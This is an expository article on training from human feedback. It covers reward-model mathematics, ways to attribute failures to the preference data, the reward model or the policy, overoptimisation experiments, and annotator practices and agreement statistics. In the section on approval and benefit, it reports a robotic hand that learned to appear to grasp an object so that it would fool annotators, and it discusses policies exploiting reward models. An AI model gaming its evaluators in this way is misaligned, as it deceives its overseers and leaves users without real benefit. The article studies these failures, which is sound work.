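# Preference data and reward models as separate sources of failure in training from human feedback

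## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The reward in RLHF therefore comes from a model of human choices, whereas in most reinforcement learning it comes from a rule that somebody wrote down, such as the points in a game.

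The people who compare answers are called annotators. Each choice they record is a label, and the labels together make up the preference data. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

The method suits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a clear explanation, but most readers can say which of two explanations is clearer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this as an advantage of the method and sorts the method's known problems by the step in which they arise.

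### Origins and present use

The ideas behind RLHF are older than language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces them to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The modern version began with simulated robots and Atari players, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained without access to the true score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically needed three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

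Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where models trained with 60,000 comparisons became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source text. The annotators liked these summaries, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

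A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into guiding the annotators, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback on their performance, and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human summaries.

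In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from single tasks to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in. They produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues number the steps differently from the account above. Their first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. This produces the policy from which RLHF starts. They then treat collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as one step.

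Human comparisons are still in use in 2026, alongside labels from AI systems and automatic checks of correctness. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert gives the examples of the side-by-side answers that ChatGPT shows its users, NVIDIA's openly released HelpSteer data, and image generators that let people pick from several pictures. He also reports that Arena, a company whose public leaderboard is built from such comparisons, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, though it sells evaluation, not training data.

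### Comparing answers

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the combination is risky. The policy can produce many answers, but this example uses three kinds. The correct, cautious answer is a warning that the medicines interact, an explanation of the danger, and advice to check with a pharmacist before combining them. The confident wrong answer is a fluent, unhedged assurance that the combination is fine. The evasive answer is a refusal to discuss medicines and a suggestion to see a doctor.

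An annotator might see two of these answers and pick one, or see all three and rank them. Ranking takes less work per label because the annotator reads the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six labels and nine yield 36. The answers don't all have to come from the current policy. Stiennon and colleagues mixed in summaries from the initial policy, from other models and from the people who had written the Reddit posts.

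In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for numerical scores instead of comparisons, but people struggled to give fine-grained scores consistently. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

A drawback of comparisons is that each label records only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, not the reason for the choice. If one annotator picks the cautious answer because it is correct and another picks it because it is longer, they produce the same label.

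### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer, instead of a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

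To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every answer a positive strength s and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength, s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as e^r, where e is about 2.718 and r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives:

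P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt is modelled as P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from the preferences. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, it must be the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

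The formula implies that gaps between scores add up. If annotators prefer the cautious answer to the confident wrong one 73% of the time, and the confident wrong one to the evasive one 73% of the time, they should prefer the cautious answer to the evasive one 88% of the time. Real annotators may choose differently, in which case no three scores fit their choices exactly. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula also implies that a gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much the difference matters. If 73% of annotators prefer a tidier layout, the tidier answer leads by 1, the same margin that separates a correct warning from a dangerous reassurance in the example.

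The formula also implies that annotators rarely make mistakes when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, they should pick the worse answer less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too optimistic, and assumed instead that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until its predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

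loss = − average over all labels of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the annotator chose ("w" for winner), y_l the answer the annotator rejected ("l" for loser), r(x, y) the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and log the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the label adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the label adds 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the label adds 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most where its scores disagree with the label. When 100 annotators label the same pair and split 73 to 27, the loss for that pair is lowest when the majority's choice leads by 0.99, the value the Bradley–Terry formula gives.

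Developers rarely have 100 labels for a pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several annotators. A single label doesn't show what percentage of annotators would prefer each answer, so the reward model has to combine labels from thousands of similar prompts. The score for the cautious answer about medicines will therefore depend partly on what annotators chose for other questions.

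The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the labels don't determine the rewards' absolute level. If the three medicines answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, adding 10 to each leaves the gaps at 1, 1 and 2, and the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*, along with a second lemma that adding such a constant does not change the best policy either. A score of 12 for an answer about medicines and a score of 3 for a poem are therefore no evidence that the medical answer is better. Developers usually choose the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the answers their annotators had written averaged zero.

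### Using the scores

The developers want to raise the target reward, the score an answer would get if someone judged it by what the training is for. In the example, the training is for giving correct and usable advice about the medicines. The score the developers can compute is the proxy reward, which comes from the reward model.

The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the policy, but the policy must generate N answers for every reply. Suppose the policy gives the cautious answer 20% of the time, the confident wrong one 50% and the evasive one 30%, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 as before. With N = 4, the user gets the cautious answer whenever at least one of the four samples is cautious, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

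Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with better scores become more probable. All four of the early language-model and robotics papers used algorithms that limit how far the policy moves in one update or keep the updates stable; for language models the standard choice was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises:

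E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average proxy reward over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is normally the policy as it was before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y after prompt x. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

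Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their annotators judged only style.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for a method without a separate reward model. The best policy takes each answer's probability under π_ref, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A constant added to every reward multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and the rescaling removes it. For a real language model nobody can carry out the sum over all possible answers, and PPO only approximates the solution, but with three answers it is a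 short calculation:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Initial policy | Best-of-4 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and cautious | 2 | 20% | 59% | 47% | 96% |
| Confident and wrong | 1 | 50% | 40% | 43% | 4% |
| Evasive | 0 | 30% | 1% | 10% | under 0.1% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A low β lets the policy follow the reward model almost without restraint, while a high β keeps it near its starting point. Following the reward model closely helps only when its scores are right. If the scores of the cautious answer and the confident wrong answer are swapped, either because the confident tone misled annotators or because the reward model learned something the labels did not support, best-of-4 returns the wrong answer 94% of the time, and the best policy at β = 0.25 gives it 99% of the time.

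## What makes a failure belong to the data, the reward model or the policy

A bad answer from a trained model does not show which step of training caused it. Suppose the policy's output confidently describes a dangerous combination of medicines as safe. Annotators may have preferred answers like this for their confident tone. The reward model may have generalized incorrectly from sound labels. Or the policy may never have produced the correct warning during training, so the warning was never rewarded.

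### The substitution test

One way to tell whether a failure comes from the data, the reward model or the policy is to replace one stage with an ideal version, leave the others unchanged, and train again. If the failure disappears, the replaced stage caused it.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested how much correcting each component would improve a system that writes captions for pictures. A detector lists the objects and activities in the picture, a language model turns the list into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits best. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, and the researchers fed the correction back into the system and used other ratings to check whether the final captions had improved. Correcting the reranker's output improved the system by 27%, the detector's by 18% and the language model's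 by 3%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

For RLHF, the difficult part is saying what "ideal" means. It is tempting to say that an ideal reward model gives every answer its target reward. But such a model would bypass the labels altogether, so replacing the reward model would also cure every mistake the annotators made, and the reward model would get the blame for them. The definitions have to respect what each stage receives from the one before:

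- Ideal preference data cover the same pairs of answers, but the labels favour the answer with the higher target reward.
- An ideal reward model correctly predicts how the annotators would choose between any two answers, including answers that nobody labelled.
- An ideal policy stage samples every good answer often enough to learn from it, and raises whatever score the reward model gives.

### A worked example

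For example, a prompt might have three common answers, A, B and C, with target rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A fourth answer, D, is rare and has a target reward of −1, and no annotator has seen it. The initial policy gives A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 29% and D 1%, for an average target reward of 0.99. Training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with β = 0.25. If every stage works, the trained policy gives A 98% of the time and the average target reward rises to 1.98.

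Now suppose the annotators reverse A and B, and the reward model fits their labels perfectly. B gets a score of 2 and A a score of 1, and the trained policy gives B 99% of the time. Correct labels would solve the problem, but a better reward model would still predict the reversed choices.

In another variant, the labels are right and the reward model scores A, B and C correctly, but it gives D a score of 3. Training raises D from 1% to 64% and leaves the average target reward at 0.07, far below its starting value. The existing labels need no correction, so the fix is a reward model that scores D at −1. No dataset covers every possible answer, and the reward model is meant to score the unlabelled ones. One could still reasonably call this a gap in the data, since new labels on D would probably help too.

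A stronger penalty can hide this fault. At β = 1, D reaches only 5%, and training raises the average target reward to 1.40. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the average proxy reward from 1.61 to 2.63 but drops the target reward to 0.07, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

In the last variant all the scores are right, but the initial policy gives A once in a million answers and B 70% of the time. The trained policy settles on B. An algorithm that learns from samples would have about a 10% chance of seeing A at least once in 100,000 answers. One can fix this by making the policy produce A more often, for example by first fine-tuning it on human-written answers like A.

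The table gives the average target reward after training.

| Fault | No repair | Correct labels | Ideal reward model | Policy that samples A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators reverse A and B | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Reward model scores D at 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.98 | 0.07 |
| Policy almost never samples A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

### Faults that combine

Replacing one stage at a time can miss a fault. If the annotators reverse A and B and the policy also almost never samples A, the average target reward is 1.00. Correcting only the labels changes it to 0.99, and improving only the policy changes it to 1.01, but doing both raises it to 1.98. Either fault is enough to keep A out of the output, so a researcher who tested the stages separately would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. Testing combinations as well avoids this mistake, and the failure can then be attributed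 to the smallest set of stages whose joint replacement removes it. Nushi and colleagues recommend the same for components whose errors are entangled.

In other cases, any one of several repairs would be enough. The captioning system described one picture as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen a caption containing a doubtful word. A better detector would presumably have prevented the caption, but a better reranker might have too. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which discusses the same caption, concludes that it is hard to blame a single component and raises the question of where to spend a limited budget.

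Faults in different components can also cancel out. In another picture, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

Something similar can happen between a reward model and a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs. In the simplest version of the analysis, the push that training gives an answer is the answer's current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. A common, mediocre answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability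 of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.01 × 1.44 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as much. The policy comes to give mostly the mediocre answer and stalls there. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy learned the best answer without stalling, so correcting that error would have slowed training.

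Their proof assumes a very simple policy and a single prompt, but they saw the same effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, giving half the reward for following just one could leave the model following only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In some runs, though, giving half the reward for one instruction worked better.

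### Approval and benefit

Suppose a reward model predicts perfectly which answers annotators will approve of, but the developers wanted answers that benefit the user. Casper and colleagues list this problem under human feedback, because people can be misled, so a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what gets a good evaluation. They list it again under the reward model, because the model learns to reflect approval instead of benefit.

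They also describe a robotic hand that researchers trained from human feedback to grasp an object. The annotators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. A perfect reward model would still have predicted their approval, and a better policy would have produced this illusion more reliably. Labels from people who could see the scene from a second angle would have removed the incentive. By the substitution test, the fault lies in the data.

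Developers can build an assumption about how annotators err into the reward model's training, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of choices are random. This works for errors whose pattern is known. But the labels for the robotic hand look the same whether the annotators saw a real grasp or an apparent one, so the correction has to come from information outside the labels.

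### Sorting the known problems

The taxonomy of Casper and colleagues is close to the substitution test. In it, reward model problems are those that can arise even when the feedback is good, and policy problems are those that can arise even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations. A small extra group covers problems with training the two together.

They also divide the problems into tractable ones, which better methods within RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which are serious enough that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The table counts the 23 problems they discuss.

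| Source | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and unrepresentative annotators | 4, including tasks too hard to judge and annotators who can be misled |
| Reward model | 1, the difficulty and cost of evaluating it | 4, including wrong generalisation from correct labels |
| Policy | 4, including unstable training and loss of variety | 2, including failure in new situations despite correct rewards |
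| Joint training | 2, including shifts in the data | 0 |

The source of a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. A careless label and a label from a deceived annotator are both faults in the data, but giving annotators more time helps mainly with carelessness. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft, and some of their placements are debatable. They mention confident wrong answers under feedback, because annotators may rate confidence highly. Under the policy, they describe a different cause. If the pretrained model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to reward confidence itself. If the annotators were choosing the correct answers, the substitution test would place that second fault in the reward model.

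### The objection that the stages are entangled

The substitution test assumes that the stages can be swapped independently. In practice, developers often repeat the whole cycle, and the policy from one round produces the answers that annotators label in the next. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates then become more common in the answers, while features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, further feedback can hardly correct the error.

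In the worked example, two random answers are an A and a B 24% of the time before training, but under 3% of the time after training on reversed labels, because A has become so rare. Even if the developers then hired perfect annotators, few of the new pairs would let them correct the mistake. An overrated answer is easier to catch. After the reward model has scored D at 3, 46% of new pairs compare D with a different answer, so competent annotators would soon mark it down.

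A more basic problem, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, is that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the answers, even with unlimited data. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry turns each percentage into a gap between two scores, and the gap between A and C must equal the other two gaps combined, so no three scores match these choices exactly. The pairs that appear most often in the data influence the fit most. Different policies produce different pairs, so the best-fitting scores differ even when the annotators are the same.

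Developers also often judge a reward model by training a policy on it and evaluating the policy's answers. As Casper and colleagues note, the result then depends on the training algorithm and its settings. Training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so they tend to fail together. A reward model that ranks answers correctly can still be ineffective for training a particular policy if its scores barely differ among the answers that policy produces.

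This objection means that a reward model can't be judged without considering the policy it will train. It is still possible to ask the narrower question of what happens when one stage changes, given a particular starting policy and group of annotators.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

Researchers can answer that question under controlled conditions by replacing the human annotators with a gold reward model. Its scores define the target reward, so researchers can create labels known to be correct and measure exactly how far the policy later strays from the target.

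Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as their gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always in favour of the answer with the higher gold score. They then fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With flawless labels, the gold reward still rose at first and then fell as they optimised harder against the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

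R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are fitted numbers (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines from there. Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores, and more data helped too. A larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation: the gold scores of a 6-billion-parameter policy and one with 1.2 billion peaked at almost the same distance. That is good evidence that the reward model, and not the annotators, caused the decline in this experiment, though two policy sizes are few.

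Researchers can also vary the labels alone. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fitted the proxies to up to 300,000 correctly labeled comparisons, and then to the same comparisons in the same order with noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. In both cases the best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although the fit was looser with noisy labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. Other researchers have deliberately corrupted labels to test how many wrong ones a reward model can tolerate.

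They also proved, for a simplified model, a limit on what any policy can gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more labels do not raise the limit when K is smaller, and letting the policy move further does not raise it when the term with M is smaller.

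Neither experiment includes the feedback loop that the objection is about. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) include it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote new answers, a gold reward model labelled them, and the researchers fitted a new proxy reward model and trained the policy again. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, most of all when they kept the labels from every round. However, most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

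Policies that restarted from the original model in each round did best. When each round continued from the last policy, training did not recover from overoptimisation in the second round, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, despite fresh labels and a new reward model. A substitution test therefore has to rerun the training from the beginning. Swapping in a better reward model halfway through may change little, because the policy is already overoptimised.

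Gold reward models are poor substitutes for people in some respects. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. But the gold model and the proxy are both language models with similar training, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to human annotators. A gold reward model also gives every answer a single score, so its underlying preferences can never conflict in the way that forces a Bradley–Terry fit to compromise. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they leave testing with human preferences and training a policy to future work.

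The most serious gap is between approval and benefit. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimisation and the main limitation of their work. Their set-up cannot detect this mismatch because the model that supplies the labels also defines the target reward.

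## How preference data are collected and how their quality is measured

Human labels cost much more than labels from a gold reward model, and the companies that buy them publish little about how they collect the labels. Lambert counts this among the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides 40,476 comparisons, the instructions given to annotators and a table of the annotators' locations, which makes it the best documented recent set.

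### From prompt to label

Wang and colleagues took their coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users, from before April 2023. They took their general and scientific prompts from WildChat, a larger and newer collection. For each prompt, they generated answers with two different models from a pool of 17, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters.

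Annotators can also write the prompts. In an early Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with the model and, at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. With this method, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply.

The usual interface shows the two answers side by side. Beyond that, designs vary, and Lambert thinks nobody has studied the effects of small changes well. He suspects, for example, that people may find a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

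Most interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A 5-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one answer. HelpSteer3-Preference has six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), plus one for pairs in which neither answer is valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) say they left out the tie in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the dataset's predecessor, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

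An annotator for HelpSteer3-Preference rates each of the two answers about the Python function from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before comparing them. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools, and they are asked to justify their choice in a sentence or two. For code, they should consider whether the program has enough comments and follows an established style.

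The instructions given to annotators partly determine what the labels mean. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. An annotator who follows instructions perfectly could therefore choose differently under different instructions. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how much the wording of the instructions matters.

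Suppose five annotators give the Python pair scores of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores closest to each other, here −2, −2 and −1, and average them to −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning the first answer is "better". They discard a pair if any annotator marked both answers invalid, or if the closest three scores differ by more than 2. They keep pairs whose average rounds to zero in the public dataset but don't use them to train reward models.

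The standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of the preference, so the −2 becomes an ordinary label in favour of the first answer. Anthropic also reduced its eight-point scale to a binary choice. The reward model is not trained on the strength of the preference or on the votes of the two annotators who preferred the second answer, though some versions of the loss do use the strength.

### Contracts, batches and clicks

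Most developers buy labels from specialised companies such as Scale AI. Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side. Buyer and vendor first agree on a contract and detailed instructions. For mathematics or code, the buyer has to book annotators weeks ahead. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000. The buyer uses the first batches to calibrate the instructions and has to discard a larger share of them than of later batches because of poor quality. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model.

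Buying preference data from a vendor doesn't always work. A team without a functioning training pipeline can't tell the vendor what to change, and may spend the last weeks of the contract paying for comparisons between answers from models it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that were never used in a final model. He also reports that default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may help explain why so few datasets are open. This is one practitioner's account, and larger contracts can differ considerably.

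Chatbot users provide feedback for free. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, which gives an ordinary preference label. More often, they show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. A click on one of these doesn't compare two answers, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't use it directly, and developers must use another algorithm or keep the clicks for evaluation only. Users also choose which answers to rate. Casper and colleagues warn that user data can be biased and that malicious users could poison it.

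### Who the annotators are

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. They screened candidates on how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

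Anthropic selected its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It did not select for agreement. Casper and colleagues report that the initial pool was 82% white and that 68% of the workers hired from it were white.

HelpSteer3-Preference involved more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those who labelled scientific prompts needed a relevant degree, those who labelled code needed work experience as software engineers, and those who labelled multilingual prompts had to be fluent in the language. The groups differ a lot by location:

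| Type of prompt | Share of dataset | Most common locations of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | United States 57%, Britain 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 12% | United States 59%, Britain 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | 22% | United States 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 20% | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

The vendor may matter as much as the country. Scale AI's annotators, who labelled everything except the multilingual prompts, mostly rated one answer "better" than the other. The multilingual annotators, who worked for Translated, more often chose "slightly better", and their average ratings cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies train annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

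Few projects document their annotators this well. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but annotator training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Guidelines were released for 34.1%. A language model extracted these details about as reliably as human readers did. The tasks cover all kinds of annotation, not only preference data, and some annotators may have been trained even though the papers don't mention it.

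### Agreement between annotators

The most common measure of quality is raw agreement, the share of pairs for which two annotators choose the same answer. For example, two annotators might label the same 100 pairs as follows:

| | Annotator 2 picks the first answer | Annotator 2 picks the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks the first answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Annotator 1 picks the second answer | 18 | 32 | 50 |
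| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 32 pairs, so raw agreement is 72%. But two people who chose at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks each position. By chance, both would pick the first answer 0.50 × 0.58 = 29% of the time and the second 0.50 × 0.42 = 21% of the time, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

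Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a language model's annotations agreed with each other on 92.6% of items, but their kappa was 0.067. They had marked almost everything as correct, so chance would produce agreement of about 92%. This is less of a problem for preference data if the order of the answers is random, because chance agreement is then close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one.

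The early laboratory datasets had raw agreement between 63% and 77%, which by this rule corresponds to kappas of about 0.26 to 0.54. The lowest figure is the agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% for a separate group.

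Agreement is not clearly better in more recent studies, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). *HREF* (2024) reports 67.0% agreement for university graduates who compared answers to a range of instructions. These tasks differ from the early ones, so the figures are weak evidence about whether annotators have improved.

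Ties also make studies harder to compare. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate course label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data and allowed them to choose "no preference". The two annotators of each pair gave the same label 59% of the time, but agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. The gap was larger in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people comparing research ideas agreed exactly in 44.0% of cases but directly contradicted each other in only 10%.

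Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that experts rating emotional support reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on a quality called "Soothe" but only 0.40 on one called "Endorse". A single agreement figure for a dataset can hide such differences.

HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.890 looks far better than the figures for these other preference datasets partly because of how Wang and colleagues calculated it. They used a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing "better" with "much better" lowers it only slightly. More importantly, they removed outliers first. For the predecessor dataset, they published the figures before and after filtering. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores and dropping pairs with a large spread raised it to 0.843, and then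 dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878.

The later figures are hard to interpret because keeping only the three most similar of five labels inflates agreement. If five annotators each chose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three would pick the same answer, so the labels kept would agree perfectly even though they were pure noise. The HelpSteer labels are not pure noise, since even the raw kappa is well above zero. But 0.489 is the better estimate of how closely two annotators agreed on that dataset, and 0.890 is not comparable with the unfiltered figures from other projects.

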